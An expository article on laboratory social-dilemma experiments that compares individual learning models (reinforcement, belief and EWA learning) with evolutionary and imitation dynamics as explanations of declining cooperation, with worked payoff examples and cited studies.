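# Individual Learning and Evolution as Explanations of Cooperation in Laboratory Social Dilemmas

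## What do "learning" and "evolution" mean in a cooperation experiment?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, but all earn more if all cooperate than if none do. Economists, psychologists and biologists bring people into laboratories to play such games for money, usually for many rounds, and record how much they cooperate. The amount of cooperation changes as play goes on, and more often than not it falls.

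Researchers explain changes in cooperation in two ways. One explanation is that each person learns from experience and adjusts their behavior. The other, from evolutionary biology, is that strategies that earn more spread through a group and displace those that earn less. The two explanations sometimes conflict, but researchers use "evolution" in several senses, some of which are compatible with any account of learning.

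### The two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton used the payoffs below in a much-cited 1981 paper, and *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) treats them as a baseline example. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
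| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Theorists call the 5 the temptation payoff (T), the 3 the reward (R), the 1 the punishment (P) and the 0 the sucker's payoff (S). Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns more either way, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by switching alone. Both players then earn 1, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. Most models also require 2R to exceed T + S (6 against 5 here), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

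The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Players divide an endowment between themselves and a common fund, and the experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among all members. In the version that Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, ran in Zurich, four players have 20 tokens each, and a player who contributes *g* tokens earns

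20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each group member, including the contributor, receives for each unit contributed. A token in the fund is worth 1.6 tokens to the group and 0.4 to its contributor, who therefore loses 0.6. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the other three earn 24 each. A player who contributes all 20 tokens while the others contribute nothing ends up with 8.

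These four results for a single player, 44, 32, 20 and 8, are in the same order as T, R, P and S. The cost of cooperating is harder to see here, though. Keeping all 20 tokens earns a player exactly 12 more than giving them all, whatever the others do, but the others' choices can change her earnings by 24. If she watches only her own payoff, she will see it change largely because of what the others do.

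Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, describes a cooperation experiment that needs no computer. Four undergraduates sit at a table with $5 each. They put as much as they like into envelopes, and the experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among them. A player gets back only 50 cents for every dollar he or she contributes, so the standard prediction is that nobody contributes. The experimenter can generally expect to find between $8 and $12 of the possible $20 in the envelopes.

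### Rounds, partners and feedback

A round is one play of the game. A supergame is a complete series of rounds between the same players. A laboratory session may contain one supergame or several, each with new partners.

Repeating the game gives players no reason to cooperate if they know how many rounds there will be. Both should defect in the last round, because no later round can reward cooperation. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. If the game instead continues after every round with some probability δ, there is no known last round from which to start the argument. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until she defects once, and then defects for good. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating throughout earns her an expected total of 3/(1 − δ) over the supergame. Defecting throughout earns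 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns more if δ is above one half, which corresponds to an expected length of more than two rounds.

This makes learning hard to study. A person who cooperates early may be trying to encourage others to cooperate later, and a person who stops near the end may have understood the game fully from the start. Ledyard complained that repetition mixes the gains from contributing now with the gains from signaling to others, and that without further controls nobody could tell strategy from learning.

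Experimenters have found two ways round the problem. The first is to reshuffle the groups. Fischbacher and Gächter drew new groups of four for each of ten rounds, from sessions of 20 or 24 people. A player had a 72 percent chance of meeting a given groupmate again, but only a 2.58 percent chance of meeting the same complete group. Players were also anonymous, so they could not recognise earlier groupmates and had little point in building a reputation. The second is to let people play many supergames with changing partners. Rossetti and Hilbe note that this separates strategic play within a supergame from learning across supergames. Cooperating until the last few rounds of every supergame is a strategy, whereas a change in a player's opening move from one supergame to the next is probably the result of learning.

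Experimenters also differ in what they tell players after each round, which limits the kinds of learning that are possible. Fischbacher and Gächter's participants saw the sum of contributions in their group. In a 1984 experiment by Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas, described by Ledyard, players saw the group total and their own returns, and could call up the same figures for earlier rounds. Some experimenters show every groupmate's payoff. At the opposite extreme, Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* included a black-box treatment, in which people put virtual money into a box and saw what came back, without knowing that other people were involved.

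In the black box, a player can learn only from her own payoffs. A player who also knows the group total can judge how generous the others are. She still cannot use payoff-biased imitation, which means copying another player's action or strategy because that player earned more, because in a group of four she cannot tell from the total who earned most. Imitation of this kind can therefore explain the decline in cooperation only if players get feedback about individual players.

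### The pattern to explain

In the 237 published games that Burton-Chellew and West collected, average contributions start at 49 percent of the endowment and fall by 2.4 percentage points a round. Fischbacher and Gächter saw contributions decline in all six of their sessions, and they list several prisoner's dilemma experiments in which cooperation also declined.

The fall is not equally steep everywhere. In the experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, contributions over all treatments went from 51 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the tenth. That average combines two quite different patterns:

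| MPCR | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 26% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 67% | 57% |

Contributions hardly declined when the return was higher. Ledyard reports two early experiments with low returns in which contributions fell from 50 to 9 percent and from 68 to 8 percent. The players in those experiments did not know how many rounds they would play, so a plan to defect in a known last round cannot explain the decline.

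### What learning covers

Individual learning is a change in a person's behaviour in response to his or her own experience, but this definition doesn't specify what the person learns. Ledyard wondered whether the early declines in contributions occurred because subjects were learning how to work out the best choice, how to read the payoff tables, or whether the others were "fair". Any of these would make contributions fall. Payoff-based learning is narrower, because the player uses only her own past actions and payoffs, repeating what has gone well and dropping what has gone badly. Someone who contributes less because her groupmates have disappointed her has also learned, but what she has learned is about other people.

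*The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, lists learning as one of six processes that can make behaviour better suited to its circumstances. Thinking (within a single decision), learning (across decisions) and development work on individuals, while market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution work on populations. These processes have very different time scales. The paper's example of genetic evolution, selection on the gene that lets adults digest milk, took between 2,000 and 20,000 years, whereas a session in Zurich lasted about 90 minutes.

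### Three uses of "evolution"

**Genetic selection in the past.** People may have inherited dispositions that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Cooperators give something up to help others, so cooperation can evolve only if it brings some advantage to them or their kin. Rossetti and Hilbe stress that the advantage need not be immediate. For example, a partner might return the help a year later. This is the idea behind direct reciprocity, the tendency to repay other people's cooperation. Such selection took place before the experiment began. It could explain why participants are inclined to cooperate at first, and perhaps why they react as they do to a selfish groupmate.

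**Cultural selection.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the "evolution" in evolutionary game theory need not be biological, and often means change in beliefs and norms over time. A strategy spreads when people copy or teach it and disappears when they give it up, even though the same people remain. Most of this change, like genetic change, would have happened before the session, but copying could also happen between rounds, when genetic change could not.

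Some papers use evolutionary equations to describe change within a session, and this usage causes most of the confusion. In *Can evolutionary dynamics explain free riding in experiments?*, Miller and Andreoni (1991) applied the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary theory, to the public goods game. The equation tracks the share of a population that uses each strategy. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, and the change is faster the further its payoff is from the average. Since low contributors always earn more than high contributors in the same population, the average contribution gradually falls. The simulated paths resembled the experimental ones, including the slower decline seen with a higher marginal per capita return (MPCR).

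Miller and Andreoni offered several interpretations of their equation, without assuming that anybody reproduced between rounds. The "strategies" might be individuals, or they might be ideas inside one player's head, which she draws on at random and trusts more or less depending on how well they do. People might also care how they do relative to the average, so that anyone who gives more than most feels exploited and cuts back. Or they might adjust faster the further they fall short of some reference point. The same equation can describe all of these psychological processes. It also has no fixed timescale, since the simulations ran for 70 "generations", which do not correspond to any particular number of rounds. The resemblance between the curves is therefore evidence that something in the laboratory favours better-paying actions, but only weak evidence about what that something is.

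### Nobody is born in a laboratory

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) note in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* that biologists who speak of evolutionary dynamics usually mean birth and death rates, whereas social scientists mean learning and imitation. No one is born or dies during a laboratory experiment, so strategies can undergo selection there only if people change their minds.

Their own experiment shows how well an evolutionary model can predict play on those terms. They used Hawk-Dove, a game about conflict over a resource. Two Doves earn 9 each, two Hawks earn nothing, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk earns 15 and the Dove 3. Groups of ten or twelve students played two-minute periods in continuous time, so they could switch strategies at any moment. When everyone played against everyone, evolutionary theory predicted that two thirds of choices would be Hawk, and play settled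 close to that. When the experimenters split the same students into two populations and matched each only against the other, theory predicted that one would become all Hawks and the other all Doves. Play moved clearly in that direction, even though that outcome is very unequal and nobody had told the students which arrangement was in force.

That is an impressive result for the theory, but it does not identify the process behind the behavior. The predictions follow from any rule under which the better-paying action becomes more common, and many rules do this. The replicator equation is one special case, which imitation can produce in some circumstances. Oprea and colleagues add that most of the ways in which humans plausibly learn differ markedly from it. This is often not a problem for economists. *Evolution and Game Theory* (Samuelson, 2002) surveys evolutionary models as a way of deciding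 whether to expect equilibrium play and which of several equilibria to expect, and for that purpose the outcome matters more than the process that leads to it. But explaining why a particular group of students stopped contributing requires identifying the process.

### Two kinds of "why"

Biologists distinguish ultimate explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from proximate explanations, which concern how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). If a woman returns a favour because she feels grateful, her gratitude is the proximate explanation. The ultimate explanation is perhaps that people feel grateful because ancestors who returned favours kept useful partners. Both can be true, and finding one does not refute the other, which removes part of the apparent conflict between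 learning and evolution.

Evolutionary models of cooperation typically offer ultimate explanations. As Rossetti and Hilbe explain, they show in which environments cooperation would be adaptive, and leave out whatever emotions or values lead people to cooperate. They are not meant to predict exact levels of cooperation. Learning is a proximate process, and the capacity to learn presumably has its own ultimate explanation. Learning and evolution are therefore not competing explanations if "evolution" means past genetic selection. But someone who uses an evolutionary equation to describe what happens between the first round and the tenth is making a proximate claim, which competes with other proximate claims about what people notice and what makes them switch.

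An explanation of cooperation in an experiment has to cover both how people behave at first and how their behaviour changes within a session. The change could come from people learning from their own payoffs, revising their opinion of the others, copying whoever earns most, or carrying out a plan they had from the start. Possible sources of the initial behaviour include evolved dispositions, culture, habits from ordinary life, and misunderstanding of the instructions.

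The 1984 data give some reason to distinguish between these. Isaac, Walker and Thomas included people who had already played in a similar session. By the tenth round, these experienced players were contributing 30 percent, compared with 44 percent for newcomers, so they seem to have learned something. But they had started at 49 percent, only slightly below the newcomers' 53 percent.

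## How do models of individual learning work?

The experienced players of 1984 had learned something, but "learned" is too vague to test. A learning model replaces it with a rule that uses a player's past rounds to calculate the probability of each action in the next round. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, note that most of the models economists fit to experiments have two parts. One formula gives each action a score, and another converts the scores into probabilities. The models differ in what raises a score and how much a player must know to calculate it.

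### Repeating what satisfies

The oldest family of learning models comes from psychology. In the late nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike concluded from experiments that animals repeat responses that bring satisfaction and drop those that bring discomfort. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller expressed this idea in equations in 1955, and Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah applied such models to the prisoner's dilemma in a 1965 book.

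The player in such a model has an aspiration level *A*, the payoff above which she counts an outcome as satisfactory and repeats the action. In the version used by Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, a payoff *r* produces a stimulus

*s* = tanh(β(*r* − *A*)).

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so *s* is positive when the payoff beats the aspiration level and negative when it falls short. β sets how strongly the player reacts to a gap of a given size. If *p* is her probability of cooperating, the stimulus changes it as follows:

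| Last action | Satisfied (*s* ≥ 0) | Dissatisfied (*s* < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | *p* + (1 − *p*)*s* | *p* + *ps* |
| **Defected** | *p* − *ps* | *p* − (1 − *p*)*s* |

Satisfaction makes the last action more likely and disappointment makes it less likely. The factors *p* and 1 − *p* keep the probability between 0 and 1.

Ezaki and colleagues placed simulated players on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, chose one action for all four games, and received the average payoff. The payoffs were the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0. Take a player with *p* = 0.5, β = 0.4 and *A* = 0.5. If she cooperates and two neighbours do too, she earns (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5, which is 1 above her aspiration level. The stimulus is tanh(0.4) = 0.38, and her probability of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.69. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

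| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff and new *p* if she cooperated | Payoff and new *p* if she defected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0.40 | 1 → 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.5 → 0.69 | 3 → 0.12 |
| 4 | 3 → 0.88 | 5 → 0.03 |

This player never counts her neighbours' choices, and her rule would work just as well if she didn't know she had neighbours. But the more they cooperated, the more likely she is to cooperate again if she has just cooperated, and the less likely she is to cooperate if she has just defected. Ezaki and colleagues use this to explain why people in experiments seem to respond to other people's cooperation.

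### What the aspiration level does

The same equations can produce very different behaviour depending on *A*. This is easiest to see with one partner and an extremely large β, so that a satisfied player always repeats her action and a dissatisfied one always switches. Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, list the five possibilities, given here for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0:

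| Aspiration level | Payoffs that make her switch | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | Repeats her first action for ever |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | Cooperates until a partner exploits her, then defects for good |
| 1 to 3 | 0 and 1 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 1 and 3 | Settles only while exploiting a cooperator |
| Above 5 | All | Switches every round |

Theorists call the behaviour in the second row GRIM, a strategy of permanent retaliation. A learner of this kind keeps defecting because defection earns her at least 1, which is enough for her, not because she wants to punish anybody.

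Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, can recover from mistakes. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The victim earns 0 and switches to defection, while the other earns 5 and keeps defecting. Both then earn 1, are dissatisfied, and return to cooperation. But a partner who always defects can exploit the strategy every other round, because the Pavlov player returns to cooperation after each mutual defection.

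With a moderate β, the learner only approximates these strategies. The player in the worked example, with *A* = 0.5, plays a noisy version of GRIM. With an aspiration level of 2, she would play a noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift.

Aspirations can also change with experience. Tanabe and Masuda let the new aspiration level be (1 − *h*)*A* + *hr*, where *h* is the speed of adjustment. Two players who keep defecting come to expect a payoff of about 1 and are content with it. If *h* = 0.1 and one of them cooperates by mistake, her partner earns 5 and his aspiration level rises to 1.4. In the next round both defect, and the payoff of 1 disappoints him, so he tries cooperating. She exploits him, which raises her aspiration level to about 1.3, while his falls only to about 1.2. When both defect in the following round, the payoff of 1 disappoints them both, and they both switch to cooperation.

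### Cooperating by accident

Two learners with fixed aspirations can also end up cooperating without intending to. Michael Macy called this "stochastic collusion" in 1991, and he and Andreas Flache analysed it further in 2002. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the 2002 model and explained its behaviour.

Their main example has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2 for both players. The stimulus is the gap between payoff and aspiration divided by the largest possible gap, and a learning rate *l* scales its effect. With *l* = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the whole process reduces to two cases:

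- If both players choose the same action, each player's *p* moves a quarter of the way towards 1. Mutual cooperation satisfies them, and mutual defection drives them away from defecting.
- If they choose differently, each player's *p* halves. The cooperator is disappointed, and the defector is delighted with defection.

The expected rise and the expected fall balance when

¼(1 − *p*)[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = ½*p* × 2*p*(1 − *p*),

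which gives *p* ≈ 0.37. Macy and Flache called such a point a self-correcting equilibrium, because the players tend to drift back to it from either side. On average, then, they should go on cooperating a little over a third of the time.

But chance can move the players away from it. Five matching rounds in a row raise *p* from 0.37 to about 0.85. Both players will then probably cooperate, which raises *p* further and makes continued cooperation more likely. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that from *p* = 0.9, there is a 44 percent chance that neither player ever defects again. If the run ends, *p* falls back, but another run eventually follows. Eventually one lasts, and after 512 rounds almost all simulated pairs were practically certain to cooperate.

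That is far longer than a laboratory session, and the result depends heavily on the speed of learning. With *l* = 1/16, the same increase takes about 45 matching rounds in a row. Izquierdo and colleagues found such pairs still fluctuating around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. Occasional mistakes also weaken the lock-in, because one accidental defection halves both probabilities.

The aspiration level matters here too. With *A* = 0.5, mutual defection is also satisfactory, so the players can lock into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. When pairs started from *p* = 0.9 and made no mistakes, about 70 percent ended in cooperation and 30 percent in defection. When players sometimes made mistakes, only mutual defection was stable in the long run. This is because one accidental defection can end a run of cooperation, but a defector who accidentally cooperates with another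 defector earns 0, and both players learn to defect even more reliably.

The model therefore shows that people could come to cooperate without foresight, trust or concern for each other, but it gives much less reason to expect them to do so within ten rounds. The conditions under which individual learners come to cooperate are still contested, according to *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023).

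### Adding up payoffs

In Alvin Roth and Ido Erev's model, which economists have used widely since the 1990s, the player keeps a running total for each action. After each round she multiplies all the totals by φ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents memory, and adds her payoff (minus the worst payoff possible in the game) to the total for the action she took. Her probability of choosing an action is that action's total divided by the sum of all the totals. The model has no adjustable aspiration level. The full version also gives a little credit to the action she did not take.

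Suppose the totals for cooperation and defection are both 10, and φ is 1. A player who cooperates with a cooperator adds 3 to the total for cooperation, and her probability of cooperating rises from 50 percent to 13/23, or 57 percent. If both totals were 100, the same experience would raise it only to 51 percent. Learning therefore slows with practice unless the player forgets, whereas a Bush-Mosteller learner reacts as strongly to the hundredth round as to the first.

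In the Roth-Erev model, a payoff never weakens the action that produced it. The worst payoff has no effect, and every other payoff strengthens the action, so mutual defection always reinforces defection. Flache and Macy showed in *Stochastic collusion and the power law of learning* (2002) that this model and Bush and Mosteller's are special cases of a more general one, and that players in both can still reach lasting cooperation by chance.

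If a model adds up the payoffs from each action, an action can score well merely because the player has used it often. Ten rounds at 3, for example, add up to more than two rounds at 5. The payoff-assessment model, by Rajiv Sarin and Farshid Vahid, avoids this by tracking a moving average of each action's payoffs. The player chooses the action with the highest current average, though random variation in mood can change the choice.

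*Learning under limited information* (Chen and Khoroshilov, 2003) compared three learning models on experiments in which people saw only their own payoffs. Payoff assessment predicted behaviour best, and simple reinforcement worst, in coordination games and under one method of sharing costs. None of the three predicted behaviour well under another method of sharing costs.

### Continuing in the same direction

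In a public goods game a player chooses an amount, and amounts have an order that she can use. A directional learner who raised her contribution and earned more raises it again. If she earned less, she turns back. One simple way to write this is

next contribution = *c* + *k* × sign(Δ*c* × Δπ),

where *c* is her current contribution, Δ*c* and Δπ are the latest changes in her contribution and her payoff, and *k* is the size of her steps. She has to remember two rounds, but needs no information about anyone else.

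This learner is easily misled. In the Zurich game, cutting a contribution by 5 tokens earns a player 3 more if nothing else changes. But if her three groupmates together cut theirs by 10 in the same round, she loses 4 from their cuts, so her payoff falls by 1 overall and she concludes that cutting was a mistake. Over many rounds such errors should roughly cancel out, and she should learn that keeping tokens earns her more. Directional learning is therefore a natural candidate to explain a slow decline in contributions.

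### Forming beliefs about others

Unlike these players, a belief learner tries to predict what others will do. In fictitious play, the simplest model of this kind, she assumes that the probability of her partner choosing an action equals the share of past rounds in which he chose it, and she picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Weighted fictitious play gives older rounds less influence. If a partner cooperated twice and then defected, the estimated chance that he cooperates next is two thirds under plain fictitious play. If each round counts half as much as the one after it, the estimate is 0.75/1.75, or 43 percent.

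In a social dilemma, however, a player who cares only about her own money in the current round doesn't need the forecast to decide what to do. Let *q* be the probability she gives to her partner cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 1 + 4*q* on average and cooperating earns 3*q*, so defecting is better by 1 + *q* and she should defect from the start. If her choices are partly random, she should defect slightly more often when she thinks her partner is more likely to cooperate. In the Zurich game, the gain from keeping tokens is fixed, so her beliefs don't affect her choice.

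Belief learning can therefore explain a gradual decline in cooperation only when combined with another assumption, such as that the player wants to match what others give or expects her partner to reward cooperation in later rounds. Her changing beliefs would then strongly affect her choices.

### A model that contains both

Reinforcement and belief learning look like different kinds of thinking, but Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, showed that one set of equations covers both. In experience-weighted attraction (EWA), each action *j* has an attraction *V*, and a number *N* measures how much experience stands behind it. After a round,

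new *N* = ρ*N* + 1

new *V*ⱼ = (φ*NV*ⱼ + *w*ⱼπⱼ) / new *N*.

Here πⱼ is the payoff that action *j* earned, or would have earned given what the other players did. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1 for the action the player took and δ for the other actions, so δ measures how much she attends to payoffs she missed. φ controls how fast old attractions fade, and ρ controls how fast old experience fades. The probability of choosing *j* is proportional to exp(λ*V*ⱼ), so a higher λ makes her more likely to choose the most attractive action.

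If δ and ρ are both 0, missed payoffs have no effect and *N* stays at 1. Each action's attraction is then a running total of the payoffs received from it, which is cumulative reinforcement. If δ is 1 and ρ equals φ, each attraction is a weighted average of what the action would have earned in every past round. A weighted fictitious player gets the same number by estimating how often her partner cooperates and then calculating her expected payoff, so a player who considers only payoffs can behave exactly like one who forms beliefs.

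Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. They estimated δ at around 0.5, between the two special cases. They generally rejected both special cases in favour of the full model, although belief learning did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

A δ of 0.5 would be close to a threshold in the prisoner's dilemma. After mutual cooperation, a player credits cooperation with the 3 she received and defection with δ × 5, so defection gets more credit if δ exceeds 0.6. Players therefore learn to defect after mutual cooperation if they give enough weight to what they could have earned, and learn to cooperate if they give it less.

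### What a player has to know

| Rule | Information the player needs |
|---|---|
| Bush-Mosteller | Her last action and payoff |
| Roth-Erev (basic form), payoff assessment | A running score for each action, from her own payoffs |
| Directional learning | Her last two actions and payoffs |
| Fictitious play | The others' past actions and the payoff rule |
| EWA with δ above 0 | Her own payoffs and what other actions would have paid |

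The rules in the first three rows are forms of payoff-based learning. Someone facing the black box could use any of them, but not fictitious play. She could use EWA only by guessing the missed payoffs, which is how Chen and Khoroshilov adapted it for players with so little information.

Modellers must also decide whether players choose between single moves or whole strategies. Most of the reinforcement models that economists had fitted to experiments did badly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because many people learn to cooperate there. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, Erev and Roth traced the failure to the assumption that people learn only about single moves. A player might instead learn which strategy works, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, simulated EWA learners who chose between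 whole strategies, and GRIM was the most common in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why it is hard to tell which rule people use

Fitting each of the many learning rules to the data and seeing which fits best may not reliably identify the rule that players used. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four statistical methods on simulated players whose learning rules he knew. All four had difficulty identifying the rule that had produced the data.

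Part of the difficulty is that the rules often make the same prediction. A player who cooperates, earns nothing and then cooperates less in the next round fits almost every rule above. Rounds of mutual cooperation distinguish the rules better, because they make an aspiration learner who is satisfied with a payoff of 3 more likely to cooperate and an EWA learner with a high δ less likely to. But these rounds become rare as cooperation collapses.

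Researchers often ignore differences between people by pooling everyone's choices and estimating one set of parameters. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that this can severely bias the comparison in favour of reinforcement and against belief learning. Suppose half the players cooperate with probability 0.9 in every round, the other half with probability 0.1, and nobody learns anything. In the pooled data, people who cooperated in the last round cooperate again 82 percent of the time, while people who defected cooperate 18 percent of the time. This difference arises because the last choice indicates which kind of person made it, but the pattern looks as though choosing an action makes people more likely to repeat it. Estimating parameters separately for each person would help, but ten rounds provide very little data for doing so.

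Researchers also tend to assume that money is what reinforces behaviour. Xie (2019) questions this assumption in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*. It is especially risky in a social dilemma, because a player who enjoys helping her group may find a round satisfying even though she lost money by contributing. A model that counts only her earnings will then misrepresent what she learned.

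A model can also fit average behaviour well without capturing how individuals play. Shachat and Swarthout fitted reinforcement and EWA models to people playing two simple games against each other, and then had new participants play against the fitted algorithms. Simulated pairs of algorithms matched average human play but varied much less than real pairs did. Against people, the algorithms responded steadily to any imbalance in their opponent's choices, even small ones that human players tended to miss. The experimenters could see this difference only when people faced an opponent whose rule was known, because in games between people both sides were adapting at once.

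## How do evolutionary models work, and when do they predict the same thing?

A learning model describes how one player's probability of choosing each action changes from round to round, whereas an evolutionary model describes how the share of a population using each strategy changes. Under some conditions, both lead to the same equation.

### The replicator equation

Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population using strategy *i*, *u*ᵢ the average payoff of that strategy, and *ū* the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, is

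rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*).

A strategy's share of the population, *x*ᵢ, grows if the strategy earns more than average. Growth also depends on the factor *x*ᵢ because when few people use a strategy, there are few parents to inherit it from or few people to copy.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let *x* be the share of cooperators, and suppose everyone meets a random partner. Defecting then earns 1 + *x* more than cooperating, just as it earned 1 + *q* more for the belief learner, and the equation becomes

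rate of change of *x* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*).

Cooperation falls from any starting point, fastest at intermediate levels, and approaches zero without reaching it.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, derive the equation from three different processes. In a biological process, payoffs are numbers of offspring. In proportional imitation, a person compares her payoff with that of someone chosen at random and, if the other person earned more, switches with a probability proportional to the difference. In exponential-weights learning, strategies accumulate scores from their payoffs, and higher scores make them exponentially more likely. All three turn into the replicator equation when the steps are very small. Starting from 50 percent cooperation, one step gives:

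| Process | Cooperators after a step of 0.1 | Cooperators after a step of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 46.9% | 38.5% |
| Proportional imitation | 46.3% | 12.5% |
| Exponential weights | 46.3% | 18.2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, larger steps change only how fast cooperation declines. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos found that large steps can keep behaviour from settling in games like Hawk-Dove, where it pays to do what others are not doing. Reproduction always leads to the equilibrium in these games, but imitation with large steps can overshoot it repeatedly and in some cases becomes chaotic. Exponential-weights learning becomes chaotic in almost all of these games once the steps are large enough. The replicator equation is therefore a safe summary only if behaviour changes little from one round to the next.

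### Rules for copying

Many evolutionary models specify what each individual does. In the Fermi pairwise-comparison rule, a player looks at one other player, chosen at random, and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_other − π_own))).

β measures how much payoffs matter. (The name comes from a formula of the same shape in physics.) With β = 1, she copies someone who earned 2 more than she did with probability 88 percent, someone who earned the same with probability 50 percent, and someone who earned 2 less with probability 12 percent. In a large, well-mixed population with a small β, these errors cancel out on average and the replicator equation reappears.

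In death-birth updating, a rule from biology, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to succeed. The human equivalent is a player who discards her strategy and adopts a neighbour's, favouring neighbours who earned more and ignoring her own payoff.

Under imitate-the-best, a player copies the highest earner among herself and her neighbours. Only the ranking of earnings matters, so a lead of one cent has the same effect as a lead of ten dollars. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) links the long-run behaviour of finite populations of these imitators to a continuous-time equation, which describes that behaviour better as the population grows.

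These rules can lead to different choices in the same situation. For example, a cooperator on a grid might play with four neighbours and earn an average of 1.5. Two of her neighbours cooperate and earn 2.25 each, because they have other cooperators around them. The other two defect and earn 2 each.

| Rule | What she needs to know | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi, with β = 1 | Her own payoff, and one neighbour's action and payoff | 69% |
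| Death-birth, in proportion to payoff | All her neighbours' actions and payoffs | 53% |
| Imitate-the-best | Her own payoff, and all her neighbours' actions and payoffs | 100% |

When people interact only with fixed neighbours, cooperators who are next to each other can earn more than defectors, which could not happen in a well-mixed population. This is the basis of network reciprocity, the prediction that fixed neighbourhoods raise cooperation because cooperators form clusters. The prediction depends on people seeing their neighbours' payoffs and copying the neighbours who earn more.

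### Exploration

Copying alone cannot bring back an action that everybody has abandoned. Modellers therefore add exploration, usually called mutation, in which a player occasionally picks an action at random, without needing any information. In the prisoner's dilemma, this adds the term μ(½ − *x*) to the replicator equation, which pulls cooperation towards one half. With μ = 0.2, cooperation settles at about 8 percent instead of dying out. A little cooperation at the end of an experiment could therefore be exploration rather than generosity.

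Exploration can also change which equilibria are stable, according to earlier work that *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reviews.

### How private learning produces the same equation

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that the replicator equation can also describe people who never look at each other. They used a version of Bush and Mosteller's learning model that the economist John Cross had proposed in 1973. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the aspiration level is so low that no payoff disappoints. A player who takes action *i* and earns *r* changes her probabilities as follows:

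new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + α*r*(1 − *p*ᵢ)

new *p*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ − α*rp*ⱼ for every other action *j*.

Here α is the size of her steps. Every payoff strengthens the action that produced it, but larger payoffs strengthen it more.

To find the expected change in *p*ᵢ, consider what she might do in the next round. With probability *p*ᵢ she takes action *i*, earns *u*ᵢ on average, and raises *p*ᵢ by α*u*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). With probability *p*ⱼ she takes another action *j*, earns *u*ⱼ on average, and lowers *p*ᵢ by α*u*ⱼ*p*ᵢ. Weighting each change by its probability gives

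expected change = α*p*ᵢ[*u*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ⱼ*u*ⱼ], summing over the other actions,

= α*p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*),

where *ū* is the player's own average payoff over all her actions. This is the replicator equation multiplied by α, with probabilities in one person's head in place of shares of a population.

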